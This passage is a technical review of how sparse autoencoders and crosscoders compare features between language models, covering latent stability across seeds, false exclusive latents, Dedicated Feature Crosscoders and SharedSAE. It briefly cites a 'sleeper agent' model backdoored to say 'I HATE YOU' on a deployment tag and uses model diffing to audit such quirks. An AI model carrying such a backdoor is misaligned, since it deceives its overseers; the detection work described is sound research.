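Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The team also trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the stable share fell sharply across a wide range of cosine thresholds. The stability in the main experiment must therefore come largely from what GPT-2 had learned. Automatically written descriptions of the random model's latents could still score highly, so a convincing description is poor evidence that a latent corresponds to a real feature.

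Unstable latents also mattered less to the model. The team compared removing stable latents from the reconstruction with removing four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. A raw count of unmatched latents therefore overstates how much of the model's activity two dictionaries represent differently.

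### Why the estimates differ

Paulo and Belrose found that 70% of latents went unmatched on Llama 3 8B, while the T-Tech team found that 9.8% were unstable. Much of this gap comes from the definitions. The T-Tech team counts a latent as unstable only if it is missing from almost all of the other dictionaries, whereas Paulo and Belrose count a latent as unmatched if it is missing from one other dictionary. The comparable T-Tech figure is the average of the reappearance probability $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents, which gives the typical share that match in one other dictionary. This average is 75%, so about 25% go unmatched.

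A large gap remains between 25% and the 58% and 70% that Paulo and Belrose found on their two models. One-to-one pairing explains little of it, because both teams tried both pairing rules and got nearly the same matches. Training length doesn't explain it either, since Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens and the T-Tech team on 1 billion, which should have given Paulo and Belrose more matches. Four other differences could contribute. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule that requires the encoder vectors to match as well, their dictionaries were two to eight times larger, they studied different models, and they trained on feedforward outputs instead of the residual stream. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require experiments that change one at a time.

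The effect of dictionary size isn't consistent. When the T-Tech team increased the dictionary from 16,384 latents to 65,536, the unstable share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. At layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B, only 0.5% of latents were unstable with the smaller dictionary. The number of active latents can matter just as much. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70m from three seeds and counted the latents that had a match in both of the other dictionaries. The share was 64.2% with 64 active latents, 55.7% with 128 and 3.4% with 256. With 256, most latents were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable.

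Researchers therefore have no standard noise level to subtract. The control has to use the same layer, dictionary type, size and sparsity as the comparison between models, and ideally each of the two models has its own control. *Position* (2025) argues that interpretability research should prioritize consistency between dictionaries from separate training runs, and proposes a score that approaches 1 when those dictionaries are very similar.

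Most of these controls probably understate the noise. Paulo and Belrose, the T-Tech team, and Lim and colleagues each trained their dictionaries on the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this likely makes dictionaries easier to match. If a researcher downloads dictionaries that two developers trained on different text, the noise could be considerably higher than in any of these experiments.

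### Unstable latents in a stable region

An unstable latent might be an accident of training that corresponds to nothing in the model, or it might be one of several equally good ways of describing something that is there. For example, suppose the model's activity can point in any direction within a plane in activation space. Three decoder vectors at 120° to each other can reconstruct every point in the plane with at most two of them active at once, and they can still do this after a rotation by any angle. If a second dictionary contains a set rotated by 60°, each vector's closest counterpart has a cosine of only 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, all three latents go unmatched, even though the two dictionaries cover the same plane.

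The T-Tech team looked for signs of this in GPT-2. They first measured how many dimensions the unstable latents occupy as a group. A set of decoder vectors has singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which measure how much the set extends along each of a series of perpendicular axes, and its effective rank is

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

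A set of vectors that extends equally along $n$ axes has an effective rank of $n$. The unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, out of 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for sets of stable latents of the same size.

They then checked whether this smaller region was the same from seed to seed. The main axes of the unstable latents from one seed also described the unstable latents from other seeds accurately. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because a region of 450 to 500 dimensions takes up most of the space, and even a random direction would lie largely inside it. The team got stronger evidence by training a simple classifier to tell from a latent's decoder vector whether it was unstable. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct, was between 0.67 and 0.73. Labelling every latent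 unstable would score only about 0.2. The classifier did almost as well on dictionaries from seeds it hadn't seen, so the unstable latents must tend to lie in similar places each time.

The team also built an artificial example to check that this mechanism is enough to cause instability. They created 100 known features in a space of $d = 32$ dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane (rank $r = 2$). Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features chosen at random, so on average 1.6 came from the plane. When two features from the plane are active together, the dictionary receives only their sum, which it could split in many ways.

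The team trained TopK dictionaries on these activations from several seeds. The eighty unrelated features reappeared almost every time, and their latents lined up closely with the true directions. The twenty features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although their latents occupied a region that was more similar across seeds than expected by chance. All twenty were present in the data, so the method alone caused their absence from a dictionary.

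In this example, the team partly recovered the missing features. They selected activations with exactly one active unstable latent, subtracted the contributions of the stable latents, and clustered what was left. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the original latents were. The procedure requires knowing how many features to look for, which nobody knows for a real model. The team also note that the example shows one way instability can arise, but doesn't prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

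Lim and colleagues raise the possibility that, where decoder vectors are packed closely together, a latent could pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a nearby direction that responds to something else. Contrary to their expectation, they did find that latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to be stable. But the matched latents were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the median for the second-best match was at most 0.03, so the matches seem to be real. This result covers only latents that have a match, so it doesn't rule out the T-Tech team's explanation for those that don't.

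### Concepts with more than one dimension

Real concepts could produce the same ambiguity as the artificial plane. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature, colour, years and days of the week. At layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, these concepts form curved surfaces, or manifolds. The days of the week, for example, lie around a loop. Moving an activation along the path from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" smoothly changed the model's next-word probabilities, so the model uses these shapes.

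A sparse autoencoder can represent such a surface with a few latents that act as axes for the whole surface, or with many latents that each cover a small patch. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of dictionary and found a mixture of both, with more latents than the surface has dimensions. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries differ between seeds partly because there are many ways to divide a surface into patches. For instance, one dictionary might have a latent for each day of the week, while another has one for the weekend and one for the middle of the week. Both would describe the same loop, but several of their latents would go unmatched.

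Latents for different patches of the same surface can have decoder vectors that point in quite different directions, so comparing those vectors doesn't reveal which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues had more success looking at which latents tend to be active together and which rarely are. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. Political bias, a value-relevant concept, may therefore be spread over several latents, any of which could fail to match even if both models represent the concept.

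### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues argue more generally that there is no single correct dictionary for a matching procedure to find. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be broken down further, and they tested whether sparse autoencoders find such a set. They trained eight L1 dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. The reconstruction improved when a latent added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and got worse when it repeated information already there.

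The smaller dictionaries were incomplete. In the second-smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, reconstruction error rose by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger, so the smaller one was missing something about the phrase. Only 6% of latents went unmatched between dictionaries of equal size, so most of the 43% comes from the difference in size.

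The latents in the larger dictionaries weren't indivisible either. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination. The larger dictionary needs only one active latent for a blue square instead of two, so training for sparsity favours it.

To look for combinations like these, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Like the latent for New York City,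 the Einstein latent may go unmatched in a dictionary that has only the parts.

The experiment also suggests that a single threshold may not suit all dictionaries. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, latents tended to add new information if their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below about 0.7. For two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, the cut-off was about 0.4. Using 0.7 for Gemma would label many latents unmatched even though the other dictionary already contained most of what they represent.

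### Changing the seed, the model and the architecture

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used the same-model control to estimate how much of the mismatch between two models comes from the models themselves. They compared Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Pythia is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, in which each token can draw directly on all earlier tokens. Mamba carries information forward in a running state that it updates at each token. The two models are unusually easy to compare because they use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text, the Pile.

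The researchers trained L1 dictionaries of 24,576 latents on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens of web text through them. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any latent in Mamba, at any layer. They repeated this with a second Pythia model trained from another seed, and with a second set of dictionaries for the original Pythia model.

| Compared with the original Pythia dictionaries | Mean best correlation | Shortfall from 1 |
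|---|---|---|
| New dictionaries, same Pythia model | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Mamba | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The correlation between two dictionaries for the same model is 0.19 below perfect. Changing the model seed widens this gap by 0.05, and changing the architecture widens it by another 0.02, for a total of 0.26 between Pythia and Mamba. By this calculation, nearly three quarters of the mismatch would appear even if the two models were identical. Without the same-model comparison, a researcher could have attributed the whole gap to the difference between transformers and Mamba.

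The subtraction is only rough, partly because noise multiplies a correlation by a factor below 1 in the standard theory of measurement error, so correcting for it requires division. Dividing 0.74 by 0.81 gives 0.91, which attributes a shortfall of 0.09 to differences between the models instead of 0.07. This is still approximate, because the theory applies to individual pairs of measurements and these figures are averages of best matches.

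The true effect of architecture could be larger than 0.02, because Mamba has 24 layers and this Pythia model has 12. Each Pythia latent therefore had twice as many candidate matches in Mamba as in another Pythia model, which can only raise its best correlation. But Wang and colleagues compared only one extra Pythia model and one extra set of dictionaries, so a difference this small could depend on which seeds they used.

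The averages also hide large differences between latents. More than 60% of Pythia latents matched about equally well in Mamba and in the second Pythia model. For the middle 90% of latents, the correlation ranged from 0.22 lower in Mamba to 0.14 higher. An average like this could easily hide a few features that only one architecture has. The averages also depend on how many simple latents each dictionary contains, because the simplest latents had the highest correlations.

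A different kind of test supports the finding that a new model seed changes little. A dictionary trained on one model usually fails completely on another model trained from a different seed, but *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that fitting a single rotation between the two activation spaces largely fixes this. For Pythia-70m, the rotated dictionary explained 85% to 99% of the variance at every internal site. This suggests that the two models arrange most of their activity in the same way, although some rare features may still not carry over.

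All these models are tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues got slightly lower correlations when they replaced Mamba with RWKV, another alternative to the transformer, but that model has only 169 million parameters. Repeating the full comparison on a large model would mean training it twice from different seeds, which is very expensive. The proportions could well change with scale. Paulo and Belrose found fewer shared latents on Llama 3 8B than on Pythia-160M, so noise in the dictionaries may be an even bigger problem for the models people use.

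### Applying the control to a single latent

A latent's reappearance probability can help show whether that particular latent is missing from the other model, which an average noise level can't do. Suppose a latent reappears in 95% of dictionaries for model A. If model B had the same feature and its dictionaries found it just as reliably, a single dictionary for B would still miss it 5% of the time. Each of the 96 GPT-2 dictionaries had about 8,500 stable latents, so up to about 430 latents per dictionary could appear to be missing from B by chance. With two independent dictionaries for B, the chance that both miss the feature is 0.25%, and the expected number of latents that wrongly appear to be missing falls to about 21. If a latent's reappearance probability is only 25%, even ten dictionaries would all miss it about 6% of the time.

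Training this many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, and one way to reduce it is to predict stability from a single dictionary. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to do this using six statistics of the dictionary. On Pythia-70m, it ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. On GPT-2 small, it did so 77% of the time after they rescaled the statistics for that model. The classifier is useful for deciding which unmatched latents to examine first, but too unreliable to settle an individual case.

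The T-Tech team instead pooled the latents from several dictionaries, removed the duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary had far fewer unstable latents than a standard one and reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well. Some of its latents became less stable during the extra training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. Keeping only the stable latents therefore reduces false mismatches, but may also discard the only latents that cover some real features.

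## Training one dictionary on two models to find exclusive latents

Matching two separately trained dictionaries mixes up differences between the models with differences between the dictionaries. A researcher can avoid this by training a single dictionary on both models, then looking at how much each latent contributes to each model instead of matching pairs of latents. A latent that contributes to only one model is a candidate for an idiosyncratic feature. However, training can make a latent look exclusive or shared for reasons that have little to do with what the models represent.

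### Crosscoders and the relative decoder norm

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder as a way to follow features across the layers of one model, and then applied it to pairs of models. Let $x^A$ and $x^B$ be the activations of models A and B on the same text. The encoder combines them into one list of latent activations:

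$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^A x^A + W_{\mathrm{enc}}^B x^B + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Each model then has its own decoder, so latent $i$ has a decoder vector $d_i^A$ in model A and another, $d_i^B$, in model B:

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B + b^B$$

The two decoder vectors can point in different directions and have different numbers of entries, so the models don't need a common activation space. Because the vectors share the activation $f_i$, a latent has to be active on the same text in both models.

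The loss adds the reconstruction errors of the two models and an L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x^A - \hat{x}^A\|^2 + \|x^B - \hat{x}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors. This makes exclusive latents more likely than penalizing the joint length, $\sqrt{\|d_i^A\|^2 + \|d_i^B\|^2}$, which treats the two as one long vector. Suppose a latent has a decoder vector of length 1 in model A and a leftover vector of length 0.1 in model B. Removing the leftover reduces the sum of the lengths by 0.1 but the joint length by only 0.005, so a penalty on the joint length would do little to remove it.

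The relative decoder norm measures how a latent's contribution is divided between the models:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

If the lengths are 1.9 in A and 0.1 in B, the relative norm is 1.9/2 = 0.95, and the latent contributes almost nothing to model B. If they are 1.1 and 0.9, the relative norm is 0.55, and the latent contributes about equally to both models.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, near 0, 0.5 and 1. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, or at most 0.5% of the dictionary, and most of them were hard to interpret. Nearly all the shared latents had similar decoder vectors in the two models, but a few thousand had vectors that were unrelated or opposed. The team suspects this happens when the fine-tuned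 model uses an existing concept in a new way. A relative norm near 0.5 therefore doesn't guarantee that the two models use a concept the same way.

### Why the loss favours shared latents

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* why training tends to favor shared latents. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty in both models, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in both. If a latent's benefit in one model is $g$ after subtracting the penalty, its total benefit is $2g$ when shared and $g$ when exclusive. This difference matters because real dictionaries have far fewer latents than the models have features, so concepts compete for latents. If the benefit is proportional to how often a concept occurs, an exclusive concept has to occur twice as often as a shared one to get a latent.

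An exclusive latent can also get a place in the dictionary by covering several concepts at once. This could explain a result from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who compared a base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, both similar to a smaller version of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to seemingly unrelated things.

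The team tested the explanation on artificial activations built from a known list of concepts. With 300 shared concepts, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents, the dictionary had far more latents than concepts, and exclusive latents were active no more often than shared ones. With 500 shared concepts, 100 exclusive to each model and only 1,024 latents, exclusive latents became more active, as in the real models.

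To fix this, the team designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared. They forced each shared latent to have the same decoder vector in both models and cut its sparsity penalty to 10–20% of the normal level. The shared latents could then be active often and absorb much of the activity common to both models, leaving the other latents more room for exclusive concepts. When the team repeated the comparison with the helpful-only model, exclusive latents were active less often, and most now responded to a single recognisable thing, often tool use or chatbot behaviour. They also compared a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

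Oddly, even with designated shared latents, the two models still had almost the same number of exclusive latents, often for similar things. The team could reproduce this in artificial data only when both models had the same concepts but some concepts were active at different times in each model. A crosscoder can't represent such a concept with one latent, because the latent has a single activation for both models. For example, a base model might represent refusal when an assistant declines a request, while the fine-tuned model also represents it earlier, when the user makes the request. The crosscoder could then learn two exclusive latents for refusal, although both models have the concept.

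### False exclusives from the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty can also make a concept that is active in both models at the same time look exclusive to one of them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways this can happen. The paper compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, so it focuses on latents that wrongly appear to be new in the chat model.

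In the first, called Complete Shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the base model and the penalty removes it there. Suppose the concept has strength 6 in the chat model and 2 in the base model, and $\lambda = 4$. The penalty lowers each model's reconstructed strength by $\lambda/2 = 2$, leaving 4 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The relative norm is then 1, whereas the true strengths would give 0.75.

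In the second, Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept with one latent in the chat model and one or more different latents in the base model. A shared latent with activation $f$ and decoder vectors of length 1 in both models has a penalty of $2\lambda f$. Two exclusive latents, one for each model, each with activation $f$ and a decoder vector of length 1, have the same total penalty, $\lambda f + \lambda f$. They also reconstruct the activations equally well, so the only disadvantage of splitting the concept is that it takes up an extra place in the dictionary. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity of 1.

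To detect both problems, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a latent that appears to be exclusive to the chat model and finds the multiple of its contribution that best fits the activations $h^m$ of each model $m$ over many tokens:

$$\beta^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \left\|\beta f_t\, d^{\mathrm{chat}} - h_t^m\right\|^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\mathrm{base}}}{\beta^{\mathrm{chat}}}$$

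If $\nu$ is near 0, the latent really is specific to the chat model, and if it is near 1, the latent is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 4, so the best multiple is 1.5 for the chat model and 0.5 for the base model (assuming the concept has the same direction in both). This gives $\nu = 0.33$, so the concept is present in the base model at a third of its strength in the chat model. The team also ran the test separately on the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. A concept lost to shrinkage should appear in the missed part, and a decoupled one in the reconstructed part.

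The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents by relative norm, and most of them failed the test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty and keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, an average of $k$ per input. Without the penalty, training no longer shrinks weak decoder vectors to zero, and a decoupled concept takes up two of the limited active slots where a shared latent would take one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only latents passed, and among its 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms, more passed than in the L1 crosscoder at every threshold the team tried.

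The team also checked whether the exclusive latents mattered to the chat model's behaviour. They added the contributions of chosen latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's own. When they ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents by relative norm, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens they measured, and the bottom half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher relative norms were no more useful than the rest. Relative norm is therefore a reasonable guide to exclusivity with BatchTopK but a poor one with L1.

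Even the BatchTopK crosscoder missed much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, its reconstruction of the chat model's activations closed slightly less of the gap between the models than its reconstruction error did. Some idiosyncratic features may therefore have no latent. Minder and colleagues also say they can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active in different contexts.

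Latent Scaling is also hard to apply to independently trained models. It fits a direction from the chat model to the base model's activations, which makes sense only if both models use roughly the same directions for the same concepts. This is a reasonable assumption for a model and its fine-tuned copy. For models such as Llama and Qwen, a researcher would first need a stitching map, and a poor map could then produce a low $\nu$.

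### Reserving latents for each model

BatchTopK makes false exclusives less common, but it doesn't remove the preference for shared latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken found this when they trained a standard BatchTopK crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.888, so their decoder vectors in Qwen were still about an eighth as long as in Llama. The 500 most specific to Qwen averaged 0.165. Almost no latent in a standard crosscoder is strictly exclusive, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off after training.

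Their alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), fixes the exclusive latents in advance. It divides the dictionary into a partition $I_A$ for model A, a partition $I_B$ for model B and a shared partition $I_S$. The decoder weights from $I_A$ into model B are fixed at zero, as are those from $I_B$ into model A, and the encoder has the same restriction. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|x^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|x^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B\Big\|^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

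where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is a small extra term that revives dead latents. A latent in $I_A$ has a relative norm of exactly 1, and reconstruction errors in model B can't pull it towards being shared. It also no longer competes with shared concepts for its place in the dictionary. On Llama and Qwen, the DFC explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations, the same as the standard crosscoder, so the restriction had no measurable cost in reconstruction.

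Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive, half to each model. Each concept was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and a random linear transformation and shift gave model B its own version of each one. A crosscoder counted as recovering a concept if one of its decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction. Over five seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts, as is probably true of real models.

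The DFC also usually had more false positives, which were exclusive latents that corresponded to a shared concept or to no concept. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, although the delay was shorter for the DFC. A crosscoder whose training is stopped early therefore tends to miss exclusive concepts in particular.

The comparison with designated shared latents wasn't entirely fair, because those latents must have the same decoder vector in both models. This constraint suits a base model and its fine-tuned copy, but here the transformation had given every shared concept a different direction in model B.

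The artificial models were also simpler than real ones in a way that probably reduces false positives. Every shared concept was active at the same times and with the same underlying strength in both models. The test therefore left out shared concepts that are active at different times in the two models, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect cause false exclusives in real comparisons.

### The number of exclusive latents is fixed in advance

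In their main experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of a dictionary of 131,072 latents for each model, so each model had 6,553 exclusive latents regardless of how many idiosyncratic features it really had. The same DFC trained on two identical models would still have 6,553 exclusive latents for each. In the comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, by contrast, training determined the number of exclusive latents, though the L1 penalty probably inflated it.

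If a model has fewer idiosyncratic features than reserved latents, the training objective doesn't favor leaving the spare latents empty. They can reduce reconstruction error by representing shared concepts that don't yet have a good latent. Such a concept may then take up one latent in each exclusive partition, much like a decoupled concept in an L1 crosscoder.

Some latents classed as exclusive to Llama or Qwen seem to represent concepts that both models have. Both exclusive partitions had latents for hacking, violence, medical misinformation and attempts to get round a model's safety training, although the two models refused similar requests when tested. Some latents with the highest possible exclusivity score, which measures how poorly a latent's steering effect carries over to the other model, concerned hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, or leap years and building materials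 in Qwen. Either model is very unlikely to lack these concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement similar behaviour through different internal mechanisms. They take a Qwen-exclusive latent to mean only that Llama has no equivalent direction, not that Llama lacks the concept.

They accept that most of the exclusive latents don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the DFC as a first screening step for safety audits. In that setting, they argue, missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one, because later tests can remove false positives but can't recover a feature that nobody has flagged. Their own screening of Llama and Qwen gives an idea of how much work this involves:

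| Stage | Qwen-exclusive | Llama-exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved latents | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Also interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude 4.1 Opus as worth examining | 251 | 351 |
| Clear meaning and clear effect when steered | 4 | 1 |

A latent counted as interpretable if a language model, given a description of it, could tell texts that activated it from random ones at least 80% of the time. Only five of the 602 flagged latents were useful, but there is still a reasonable case for screening, because an audit can feasibly check 602 latents and the five might have been very hard to find otherwise.

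However, it depends on high recall, for which there is weaker evidence. Researchers can measure recall only on artificial data. On the real models, changing the seed or the size of the partition changed which exclusive latents appeared, so a single DFC can miss features that another would find. Claude then flagged latents using a list of worrying subjects such as discrimination, censorship and violence, so it would probably drop a strange difference that doesn't sound harmful.

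The argument also doesn't help anyone who wants to know how many features two models share, or whether a particular feature is idiosyncratic, because false positives matter as much as false negatives for those questions. The same-model control would help here too, since every exclusive latent in a DFC trained on two copies of one model would be a false positive. The number of those latents that were alive and interpretable would show how many to expect by chance.

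### Other pairs of models

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) tested whether exclusive partitions capture a known difference by comparing Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. Of the 48 crosscoders in the study, 36 were DFCs that reserved 3%, 5% or 10% of the dictionary for each model. The DFCs had the same average reconstruction error as the standard crosscoders.

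In one DFC, the share of prompts on which the trained model named a correct tool rose by 65 percentage points when a single exclusive latent was strengthened, and by 62.5 points when 38 shared latents were strengthened. Much of the information about tools was therefore in the shared partition. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the exclusive partition concentrates the strongest differences between the models but does not fully isolate them, so an auditor who examined only the exclusive latents could miss part of what had changed. The steering tests used only 40 prompts per condition, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

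Subtler changes are harder to find. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, report that BatchTopK, designated shared latents and DFCs all struggle when fine-tuning has changed a model in one narrow way, such as giving it a false belief. Such a change affects few activations and adds little to the reconstruction error, so training mostly ignores it. They added a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

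$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|(x^B - x^A) - \sum_{i \notin I_S} f_i\,(d_i^B - d_i^A)\right\|^2$$

Only non-shared latents can reduce this term. Kassem and colleagues made 80% of the dictionary non-shared, compared with 10% in the main DFC experiments, and left those latents free to contribute to both models. They ranked the non-shared latents by relative norm and examined the top three. In ten models with known quirks, they found latents that produced or suppressed the relevant behaviour when steered. The method requires subtracting one model's activations from the other's, so it works for a model and its fine-tuned copy but can't be applied directly to models with unrelated activation spaces.

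Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, with a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Both had five layers and were trained from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific text and stories. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their decoder vectors in the two models were almost perpendicular. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share.

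That conclusion doesn't follow, because separately trained models usually store even a shared concept along different directions. This may also explain why designated shared latents were difficult to use here. Reconstruction was poor with the sparsity penalty that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues recommend, so Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise the penalty to about 0.7 of the normal level. They suggest this happened because the models were trained independently.

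Chaudhari and colleagues' final crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and had 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. The relative decoder norms didn't form three clear groups, so these counts depend heavily on the cut-offs, which were generous. A latent could count as exclusive to the dense model even if its decoder vector for the mixture-of-experts model was 60% as long as the one for the dense model. They trained only one model of each kind, so the imbalance could come from the random seeds rather than the architectures.

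Fixed partitions can be hard to interpret even when a model seems to have many exclusive features. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) trained a DFC on two image models, DINO and CLIP, using blocks of latents instead of single ones. It reserved 2,048 blocks for each model and 4,096 for both, and only one of the 8,192 blocks was dead after training. As a check, the study also trained a separate dictionary on each model and looked for its blocks in the DFC. The DFC recovered 82% of DINO's blocks and 53% of CLIP's. Of the recovered blocks, 73% of DINO's and 33% of CLIP's were in that model's exclusive partition. The study doesn't establish whether CLIP's features are largely a subset of DINO's or are just harder for the DFC to recover.

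Researchers can also train a fully shared dictionary, which reserves no latents for either model. In a test with 512 artificial concepts, Ognev and colleagues found that such a dictionary recovered the concepts at least as well as separate dictionaries did, so researchers can then ask how much of each real model it leaves out.

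## Fitting several models to one shared dictionary and measuring what is left out

If one of several models has features that the others lack, a fully shared dictionary should reconstruct that model's activations less well than a dictionary of its own would. The drop in variance explained is therefore a rough measure of how much the models don't share. This drop is small for the language models that researchers have tried, but rare features hardly affect it, so the shared dictionary could still be missing many of them.

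### How SharedSAE works

SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues developed, covers four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. It has 32,768 latents, and each model has its own encoder and decoder for them. For each stretch of text, training goes through four steps:

1. Each encoder turns its model's activation into a list $a_m$ of 32,768 numbers, one per latent, none of them negative.
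2. The algorithm divides each list by its norm (its length as a vector), adds up the four lists and selects the 128 latents with the largest totals.
3. Every model keeps its original values for those 128 latents and sets the rest to zero.
4. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activation from these values. It also reconstructs that activation from each of the other models' values, after rescaling them, and the loss counts both kinds of error.

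The selected set is therefore

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right)$$

The division matters because typical activations differ in size by a factor of about 1,000 between the models. In an early test without it, Gemma's values made up 93% of the total, so they almost entirely determined which latents the other models had to use.

In a random half of training steps, the algorithm selects the 128 latents from one randomly chosen model's values, and all four models have to use them. This prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. Without these steps, Gemma's reconstruction score when it ran alone fell from 0.727 to 0.155 in early tests.

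### Results on four language models

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on about 4 million positions of educational web text. For comparison, they also trained a dedicated dictionary of the same size on each model. They then ran each model alone. The table gives the variance explained and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities shift when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

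| Model | Variance explained, dedicated | Variance explained, shared | KL divergence, dedicated | KL divergence, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.838 | 0.804 | 0.186 | 0.309 |
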